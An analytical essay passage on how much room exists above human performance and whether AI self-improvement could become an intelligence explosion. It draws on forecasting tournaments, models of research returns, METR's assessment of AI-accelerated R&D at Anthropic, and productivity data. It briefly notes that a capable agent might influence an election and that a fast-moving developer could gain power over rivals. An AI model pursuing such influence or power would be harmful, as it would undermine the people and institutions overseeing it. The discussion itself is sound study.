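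With matrix multiplication they made the opposite mistake and overestimated the headroom. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes an exponent of 2 as researchers' goal. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that 2 was the right answer. If it had been, the headroom above the old record for matrices with 2²⁰ rows would have been about 170 times, instead of 5.4 times.

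### Chess

Chess has no proven ceiling, but there are signs of one. Doubling a chess program's computation has typically added tens of rating points, and stronger programs have gained less. A 50-point lead gives an expected score of about 57 per cent. The best programs now draw most of their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers often make them start from positions that favour one side.

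Experts have long believed that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a program that draws 99 games out of 100 against a perfect player and loses the other is only about 3 rating points below perfection, and no amount of extra computing power could raise its rating much. But the best programs are far stronger than any person, so human play left a lot of room for improvement.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that just giving brute-force search more computing power fails even in chess. The big improvements came from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to judge which positions are promising. A graph of one program's rating against computation therefore leaves out some of the gains possible from better design.

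*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions (2026)* points out that even an optimal reasoner can lose an unbalanced game. A perfect player at chess who starts without a queen would probably lose to a good grandmaster.

### Mathematics

Mathematics as a whole has no best possible score, because there is no limit to the number of theorems. But if a system solves a famous open problem that many able mathematicians have failed to solve, that can show there is room to perform better than people have.

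The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous of these problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. Less than a week later, Aaronson wrote that the proof "already feels like last week's news". Because Alpöge guided Claude's approach, the proof doesn't show what the AI would have done alone.

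OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 covers far more problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and that the model made progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Ninety of the 372 are on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important problems. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

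Some of these problems may have stayed open because few people had worked on them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts cost $1,000 each, the cost per problem advanced would be about $11,000, which is less than many mathematicians earn in a few months. So part of the return may come from a large amount of cheap thinking rather than better thinking. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis or matrix multiplication, which many of the best mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades.

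Speed also matters. After two weeks of very hard work, Harvey understood only a small fraction of the paper on multiplying whole numbers, while Claude seemed to understand all of it in a few minutes. Harvey concludes that AI can now do the problem-solving part of mathematical research "far better than any human".

These results show that people were far from the best possible performance in mathematics, but they don't show whether returns are diminishing. To find out, we would need to give the same problems to a series of increasingly capable models and see how many more each one solved. We also can't infer the answer from the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress, because some may be only slightly too hard for it and others may be impossible to settle.

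### Errors that no forecaster can avoid

The statement of a math problem often contains everything needed to solve it, but forecasters usually lack some of the facts that will decide the outcome. The *irreducible error* is the error that remains after they make the best possible use of the available information.

Suppose that, given all available evidence, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), so lower scores are better.

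| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.22 |

Moving the forecast from 50 to 60 per cent improves the score by 0.03, and moving it from 60 to 70 improves the score by only 0.01. That brings the score to 0.21, the best anyone can expect with this evidence. Someone with a reliable private poll might say 95 per cent and score better. The irreducible error therefore depends on the information available, and a cleverer forecaster may be better at finding more information.

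In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors about the future, so predicting further ahead requires far more precise measurements. If errors double every day and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown 1,000-fold, the forecast is useful for about ten days. A perfect mind could reach that limit but not pass it without better instruments, and making every instrument 1,000 times as precise would add only about ten more days. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) argues that finite precision limits long-term prediction for any algorithm, however intelligent.

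That limit applies to only some of a system's properties, though. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of the air in a room. Nobody can predict the path of each molecule, but a simple law relates the air's pressure to its temperature and volume. Similarly, forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year, but they can say that July will be warmer than January.

Error that looks irreducible to people might also contain patterns too complicated for them to notice. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith calls such patterns "cloud laws". His main example is human language, which linguists struggled for decades to reduce to simple rules but AI systems learned to produce fluently. Smith suggests that parts of economics and politics could be similar, but nobody yet knows how much of the error in political forecasts comes from such patterns.

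### Can AI beat trained forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters, arguing that geopolitical events have a high irreducible error and that people are already close to it. Forecasting tournaments can test this claim about how much room for improvement is left.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasting bots. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals, and zero means they did equally well. The table uses figures from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

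| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still slightly ahead in summer 2026, but the gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring.

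A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the team of the best ten. Having more bots didn't make up for lower quality, at least when Metaculus combined good bots with weak ones.

Other comparisons look slightly better for AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI was probably level with skilled human forecasters on the institute's own test, ForecastBench. In late August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for people and bots, and bots held five of the top ten places. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was describing AI as equal to or better than the best people on standard forecasting questions.

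Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has narrowly held so far. AI has caught up with trained forecasters, but these tournaments don't yet show it clearly outperforming a team of them. The prediction is about elections and other geopolitical events, and the tournaments cover many other subjects too, so they test it only indirectly.

Their explanation is harder to test. If people are already close to the irreducible error, the bots' score should level off near zero; otherwise, it should keep rising well above zero. The bots improved by about 19 points between spring 2025 and spring 2026 and by only 1 point since, but this is weak evidence that they are levelling off, because the last two tournaments were only a few months apart and the change between them is small enough to be luck.

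Detecting a small lead takes many questions. In the election example, suppose one forecaster always gives the correct 70 per cent and another always says 60. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions of this kind before the better forecaster's average lead was twice its standard error, a usual threshold for ruling out luck. AI could therefore already be slightly better than the professionals, and a single tournament might not show it.

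Even when the room for improvement in a score looks negligible, a small lead in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Suppose someone wins 52 per cent of even-money bets and stakes 4 per cent of their money each time. They will typically have about twice as much as they started with after 1,000 bets, and about 3,000 times as much after 10,000, if enough people are still willing to bet against them.

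*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the founder of one forecasting company described turning $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander believes the founder, but a single success is weak evidence of skill. Turning $35 into $2 million takes about sixteen doublings, and if 65,000 people each staked everything on sixteen fair coin tosses in a row, we would expect about one to win every toss. Records of every AI forecaster's bets, including the ones that lost money, would be much stronger evidence.

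### From scores to power

Much of the difference between these tasks comes from what people lack when they fail. A stuck mathematician usually lacks an idea, which more thinking can supply, while a forecaster often lacks a fact, which thinking can't always replace. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but "doesn't produce new facts". This is too strong for mathematics, where reasoning alone established Fermat's Last Theorem. It is more persuasive for medicine or politics, where someone often has to run an experiment or wait for the outcome.

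Answers in mathematics are also easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof step by step within hours, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. A company that tries a new strategy may wait years for the result, and may never learn whether the strategy or luck caused it.

It is hard to generalise from scored tasks to power, because we know the ceiling exactly only for tasks with fixed rules, which are a small and unusual sample of what people want to do. Outside such tasks, a capable agent can sometimes change the problem. A stadium's owners can't forecast rain a year ahead, but they can build a roof. Similarly, an agent that can't predict an election might still influence it. An agent with little room to improve at prediction may therefore still have much room to improve at getting what it wants.

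Choosing what to do also requires conditional forecasts, which the standard tests leave out. For example, a government considering a new tax needs to know what will happen if it introduces the tax and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test in AI. These forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens.

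A lot of room for improvement in mathematics doesn't guarantee that improving would bring power, either. A proof that no method can multiply matrices with a lower exponent would be a major result, but it wouldn't make any computer faster. But in cryptography, a new way to solve a mathematical problem could let someone read other people's messages.

Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any AI, however intelligent. Measurements have finite precision, some problems take too much computation, and experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time. They add that these limits don't settle whether a very capable AI could do particular things, such as cure ageing. A perfect mind would still have to wait for some experiments, but we don't know how many it would need.

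## Research output and AI that improves AI

Economists have found that in many fields, each further advance takes more and more effort. Nobody can measure how far a field is from its ceiling, because research has no best possible score.

### More researchers for each doubling

The number of components that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found that in other industries, products and firms, research effort is rising substantially while progress per researcher falls sharply.

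The total return has nevertheless been enormous. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to an earlier draft, points out that 25 doublings have made chips more than 32 million times as dense. It also questions whether "harder" is the right word. The next doubling will add over 32 million times as much density as the first. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each will add nearly 2 million times as much density as a researcher did during the first doubling. Progress per researcher has fallen in percentage terms, even though each researcher now adds more components.

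Total progress depends on both the number of researchers and their productivity, so we can't infer total progress from productivity alone, or productivity from total progress alone. If productivity had fallen 18-fold while the workforce stayed the same size, a doubling would now take about 36 years instead of two, although productivity would probably have fallen less because a smaller workforce would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. We also can't tell from the steady doublings alone whether researchers became less productive, since a workforce of constant size and constant productivity would produce the same graph.

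The 18-fold figure is about the number of researchers. It shows that adding people of roughly the same ability brought diminishing returns, but it doesn't show what more intelligent people would have found.

### When research produces researchers

If AI does the research, its results can improve the researcher, whereas a better chip does not make a human engineer cleverer. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, and so on, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

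Yudkowsky argues that the key issue is the *return on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much more intelligent a system becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. This differs from both the marginal and total returns to intelligence in the outside world. A machine might transform medicine without finding a way to improve its own design, or keep improving its design but gain little power because it lacks data, tools or permission. The growth of hominid brains provides little evidence about the return on cognitive reinvestment, because natural selection made the improvements rather than the brains themselves.

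In the simplest model, a system's rate of improvement depends only on its present capability, A:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^r. The next doubling also has twice as far to go, since rising from 2 to 4 is twice the distance from 1 to 2. It therefore takes less time than the last one only if the rate has more than doubled, which requires r to be above 1. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

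| r | Effect of doubling capability on the rate of improvement | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 1.9 years | 14 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress never stops and eventually passes any level. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is about 3.4 years if r is 1.5. No real system will reach infinity, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

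Diminishing returns can make r small, but they don't necessarily bring it below 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from an equation that economists often use for research:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate some of each other's work. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find as the field advances. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how much research each computer can do, then doubling A doubles L, and the exponent r becomes 1 + λ − β. Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

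For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 52 per cent, and each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth from a fixed research staff by 24 per cent. Returns diminish in both cases, but r is 1.2, so progress still speeds up.

Moore's law would meet this condition. Chip density doubled 25 times while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times, so each doubling of researchers came with about six doublings of density. In the model, that makes λ about six times β. If twice the density meant twice as many AI researchers, the same data that show sharply diminishing returns would imply accelerating progress. Ord describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff that works this way. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second takes one because the machine researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes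 six months, so the total time never exceeds four years. The calculation leaves out the factories that each new generation of chips needs, and faster thinking would not speed up their construction by the same factor.

### The time each round takes

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, but AI improves in rounds, because someone has to train a new model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and argues that earlier models neglected it.

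If each round of self-improvement takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. It could still grow about 4,000-fold in a year if it doubled every month. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If they take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, and adding the same small amount in each would be enough.

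Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink that far. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. The fast kinds of improvement probably run out if the slow ones make no progress. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened generation times, continue at a faster but steady percentage rate once they could get no shorter, and then level off near some ceiling.

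Ord also argues that measurements over a limited period can't settle whether an explosion will happen, because r may change. A system could improve slowly at one level of capability and quickly at a higher one, or the reverse. Curves L and S pose the same problem, since they agree at the human level and then diverge. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but the outcome depends on r at levels of capability that no system has reached.

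### More able researchers or more copies

If A measures how much research each computer can do, the loop produces more machine researchers without necessarily making any of them smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". It leaves open whether enough extra copies can replace better thinking.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, separately from *efficiency*, the amount of research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Tadepalli objects to treating the two as interchangeable because this implies that enough first-year computing students could outdo a leading AI researcher. In Tadepalli's model, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research, the tasks are complements, so slow tasks hold back the rest.

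With a fixed number of human researchers and computers, progress can keep accelerating only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people become a bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and there are no more machine researchers than before.

Tadepalli measures each return in doublings. AI efficiency recently doubled about 1.33 times a year, according to a weighted combination of four estimates, while the number of staff at leading laboratories doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the required value of 1.

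To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. Longer tasks are rarer, so each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability return is 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research about 11-fold. Actual research rises that much only if there are enough machine researchers.

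These estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values:

| Fast enough to sustain acceleration | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both efficiency and capability | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the data come from periods that don't fully match. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is better supported, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations.

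The range for the efficiency return, from 0.45 to 2.52, covers very different futures. If efficiency is the limiting factor, each doubling of cumulative research eventually cuts the growth rate by about a third at the bottom of the range, raises it by 5 per cent at 1.07, and nearly triples it at the top. Estimates from particular fields disagree too:

| Field | Efficiency return | Range |
|---|---|---|
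| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Knowing exactly how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. The four estimates of this rate that Tadepalli combined range from about 9 per cent to more than threefold a year.

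The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and this need could make an explosion harder. But it treats a machine that chooses research directions better than any person as only a more efficient machine, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement. It also assumes that a few tasks always need people.

### Evidence against a self-sustaining loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, but argues that even fully autonomous research would face diminishing returns at every step. He concludes that this feedback loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

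*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports, as one of its main examples, that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that its models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. On average, each doubling of tokens came with about 7 per cent more experiments, which is a very low marginal return, at least in the number of experiments. But experiments also need computing power, which may have limited their number, and the count would not show whether AI had helped researchers choose better ones.

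Naam's October post also argues that running more agents in parallel mainly adds speed. Many problems can be solved sooner, but the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added and may level off. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a possible counterexample because many people attribute it to a large swarm of agents. But a single success doesn't show how much each extra agent contributed.

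The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion in November. Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that they found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of progress had required more research spending than the one before. They fitted a model of self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This resembles the history of chips, where density kept doubling on schedule because research effort rose about as fast as progress per researcher fell. Rising costs alone don't rule out an explosion, since β can be well above zero and still smaller than λ.

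According to Smith's summary, Naam also argues from OpenAI's data that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than Naam had expected from their coding benchmark scores.

As AI automates research, the possible output per person depends on the share of tasks left for people. Skeptics such as Theo Jaffee, whom Smith cites, emphasise that AI has not fully automated even short tasks. Suppose all research consisted of short tasks, and people spent their time only on the ones that AI failed. If AI's success rate rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the possible output per person would rise from 1.25 to about 1.7 times the level without AI. A rise from 70 to 90 per cent would increase it from about 3.3 to 10 times. Steady progress in automation could therefore bring modest gains for a long time and then very large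 ones. The real gains would be smaller, because this calculation leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work and any shortage of computing power.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will have this effect. In a September note about a chart of automation at Anthropic, he distinguishes between delegating tasks, automating them, automating a whole process and making faster progress. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next. He notes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, but they release products only moderately faster and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. If some of this work always remains, it sets a limit like the one in Tadepalli's model, and the important question is how quickly the work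 shrinks.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Naam's September post also finds no sign of acceleration, but other measurements suggest some. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several curves to past scores and checks how well each one predicts later scores. It finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures. Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models could be a single large invention, in which case the faster pace would not show that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

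METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that possibility more directly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

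| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

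If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra progress, it has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. But this figure rests on METR's guess, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers. The tests mainly cover tasks with clear answers, and the pace depends on the units of Anthropic's own capability index. Even people with inside access find it hard to say how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

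A doubled pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. AI tools might double the speed of research once, after which progress would continue at the new pace or gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. To distinguish this from a self-sustaining loop, METR would need to measure the speed-up again as the models improved and check whether it kept growing without more staff or computers. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought also treats further acceleration as a separate question from the initial speed-up, which it expects to be large because full automation would soon provide far more machine researchers than there are leading human ones.

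Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. Patel argues that in both fields a machine can check its answers and practise thousands of times. This seems right for research with quick, cheap tests, such as making a program run faster, but less convincing for ideas whose value becomes clear only after months of training a large model.

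### Speed and destination

How fast AI improves itself and how far it eventually gets are separate questions. Suppose two systems both double their capability in the first year. One has an r of 0.5 and no ceiling, so its progress keeps slowing. The other has an r of 1.5 but can never exceed eight times its starting capability.

| Time | Slowing system, no ceiling | Accelerating system, low ceiling |
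|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 2 years | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 5 years | 9.4 | 8 |
| 10 years | 26 | 8 |
| 75 years | about 1,000 | 8 |

The accelerating system undergoes the explosion, but the slowing one overtakes it after about four and a half years. So proving or ruling out an explosion doesn't establish how far AI will advance beyond its present level.

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could end a period of rapid self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict every chaotic system. A given amount of energy and material can support only so much intelligence. The limit for silicon chips may be below what physics allows, and neural networks may fall far short of the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never put into words. And a system might stall before reaching any of these limits because of flaws in the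 AI that started the process.

A new kind of chip or algorithm would raise some of these ceilings but not others. Ord points out that people often discuss an intelligence explosion as if it could stop only at perfect rationality. If it stopped at the limit of neural networks instead, the result might be far above human ability or only somewhat above it, and we can't tell which from any of the growth rates measured in 2026.

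Smith uses a similar distinction to question the whole debate. He writes that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion, and he increasingly doubts this is the right one. In his preface to Naam's September post, he argues that AI is already improving so quickly that "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike", whether or not an explosion happens first.

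Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly notes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about the direction of AI with views about its speed and scale. A reader can agree about the direction without accepting the timetable.

Smith is right that ruling out an explosion doesn't mean capability will stay low, but his prediction for 2040 also depends on progress not slowing too much, which is one of the points that Naam and METR disagree about. If capability doubles in the first year, it grows about 16,000-fold in fourteen years when r is 1 but only 46-fold when r is 0.5, and neither path is an explosion.

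The speed of progress can also matter even if AI eventually reaches the same ceiling. Ord considers self-improvement that makes progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress, and regulators and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead equal to five years of progress at the old pace, which could temporarily give it a great deal of power over the rival.

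## Economic effects of computing and AI so far

AI now solves problems that defeated the best mathematicians, yet daily life and economic growth have changed little. This contrast is the starting point for much recent doubt about the power of intelligence. In his Noahpinion essay *What will more intelligence actually do?*, Noah Smith notes that an AI model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem, while long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. Most people still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck.

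Smith quotes two writers who explain this differently. Ruxandra Teslo finds the world "weirdly unchanged" and blames bottlenecks, including governance. Clifford Sosin thinks that superintelligence has already arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental", because reasoning alone doesn't supply new facts. If Teslo is right, removing the bottlenecks would let AI have a large effect, whereas on Sosin's view a lack of new facts would still limit it. Both explanations predict slow growth for now, so we can't use slow growth to decide between them.

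### Four decades of computers

Computers have a much longer economic record than AI. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, estimated how much information technology (IT) added to American output per hour. They multiplied the growth in IT equipment and software per hour worked by the share of all income that IT earns. For example, if IT earns 2 per cent of income and the amount per hour worked rises by 20 per cent, IT adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth in output per hour. The method assumes that firms pay for computing roughly what the last unit of it adds to output, so it adds up marginal returns year by year to reach a total. Byrne and colleagues then added the efficiency gains of the industries that make IT.

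The last two rows of the table compare these contributions with the number of times chip density doubled, using the paper's dates for new generations of chips.

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour, per year | 1.56% | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| Points from using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Points from making IT more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Doublings of chip density | 7.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
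| Points from IT per doubling | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Kording and Marinescu estimate that IT contributed at most one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, and consider this compatible with their model of intelligence saturation. That figure fits the gains from using IT alone, but including the gains from producing IT raises the peak to 1.5 points.

IT added about a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour, which raised it by about 42 per cent over the 38 years and made up nearly half of its total growth. Chips became about 50,000 times as dense over the same years, so each extra unit of computing added far less than the one before, but the total return was still large.

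The return per doubling rose by more than half in the late 1990s, then fell by more than half. Part of the fall came from chip and computer factories moving abroad, but the gains from using IT followed the same pattern. A forecast based on the years before 1995 would have been too low for the next decade, and one based on the boom too high.

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Byrne and colleagues explain that computers were then too small a share of the country's equipment to have much effect on total output.

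Total returns can also be large without growth speeding up. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that neither electricity nor computers raised trend growth in income per person in the leading economy above 3 per cent a year. But at 2 per cent a year, income still grows about sevenfold in a century, and without new technologies growth might have stopped.

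### Time saved at work

For AI, the most direct estimates come from asking workers. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, St. Louis Fed, 2025) describes a November 2024 survey of American workers, in which people who had used generative AI in the previous week estimated how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. On average, AI had saved them 5.4 per cent of their working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4 per cent.

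Bick and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the productivity of the whole economy by 1.1 per cent and made workers 33 per cent more productive in each hour they used it. The overall gain was small mainly because people used AI for so few hours.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* presents newer results from the same researchers. Its 2024 figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers changed the question order and revised their estimates.

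| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

In 2024, workers saved about 0.39 hours for each hour they used AI. The additional hours of use since then saved only about 0.27 hours each, so the marginal return to using AI was below the average. This may be because newer users have jobs that suit AI less well.

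This is a return from using AI more, not from making it more intelligent. But the models also improved greatly between the two surveys, and the time saved per hour of use didn't rise. Perhaps a better model adds little to most office tasks, or perhaps workers had not yet given the better models harder work. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and it relies on workers' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

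### Pay and hours in Denmark

Official records can show whether the time saved affected people's pay or hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked such records to surveys of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as software development, accounting and teaching. The newest version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), compares chatbot users with similar non-users up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

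Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, but they already did before chatbots arrived. The study finds no effect of chatbots on pay or hours since then, and rules out average effects larger than 2 per cent. It finds no gain in pay even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

These results are compatible with real time savings. Kording and Marinescu cite savings of about 3 per cent from the Danish research. If employers passed on a third of this as pay, wages would rise by 1 per cent, an increase the study can't rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts from after 2022, so they could not measure whether the workers produced more. About 85 per cent of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks.

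Chatbots also created work. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks involved integrating chatbots into the workplace, and about a third involved checking their output or making sure people used them properly. The integration work should shrink once the systems are in place, but the checking and oversight may last as long as the chatbots make mistakes.

The study did find that chatbot users were more likely to change occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed people. But too few switched to affect the average, and people who change jobs often do so for better pay, with or without AI.

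### Growth in 2026

American productivity, measured as output per hour, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Quarterly rates vary widely, though. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) gives a rate of only 2.1 per cent for the previous quarter and reports that economists expect large gains from AI in the future.

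Output per hour was up 2.4 per cent from a year earlier. The first estimate, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower. If we convert the surveys' time savings into productivity as Bick and colleagues did, AI has also added about 0.3 points a year since late 2024. A routine revision can therefore be as large as the entire AI effect economists are trying to measure.

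Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year over the previous twelve years. AI can't explain the whole difference, because this period began three years before ChatGPT. The new rate is close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947, so the weak years before 2019 may be the exception.

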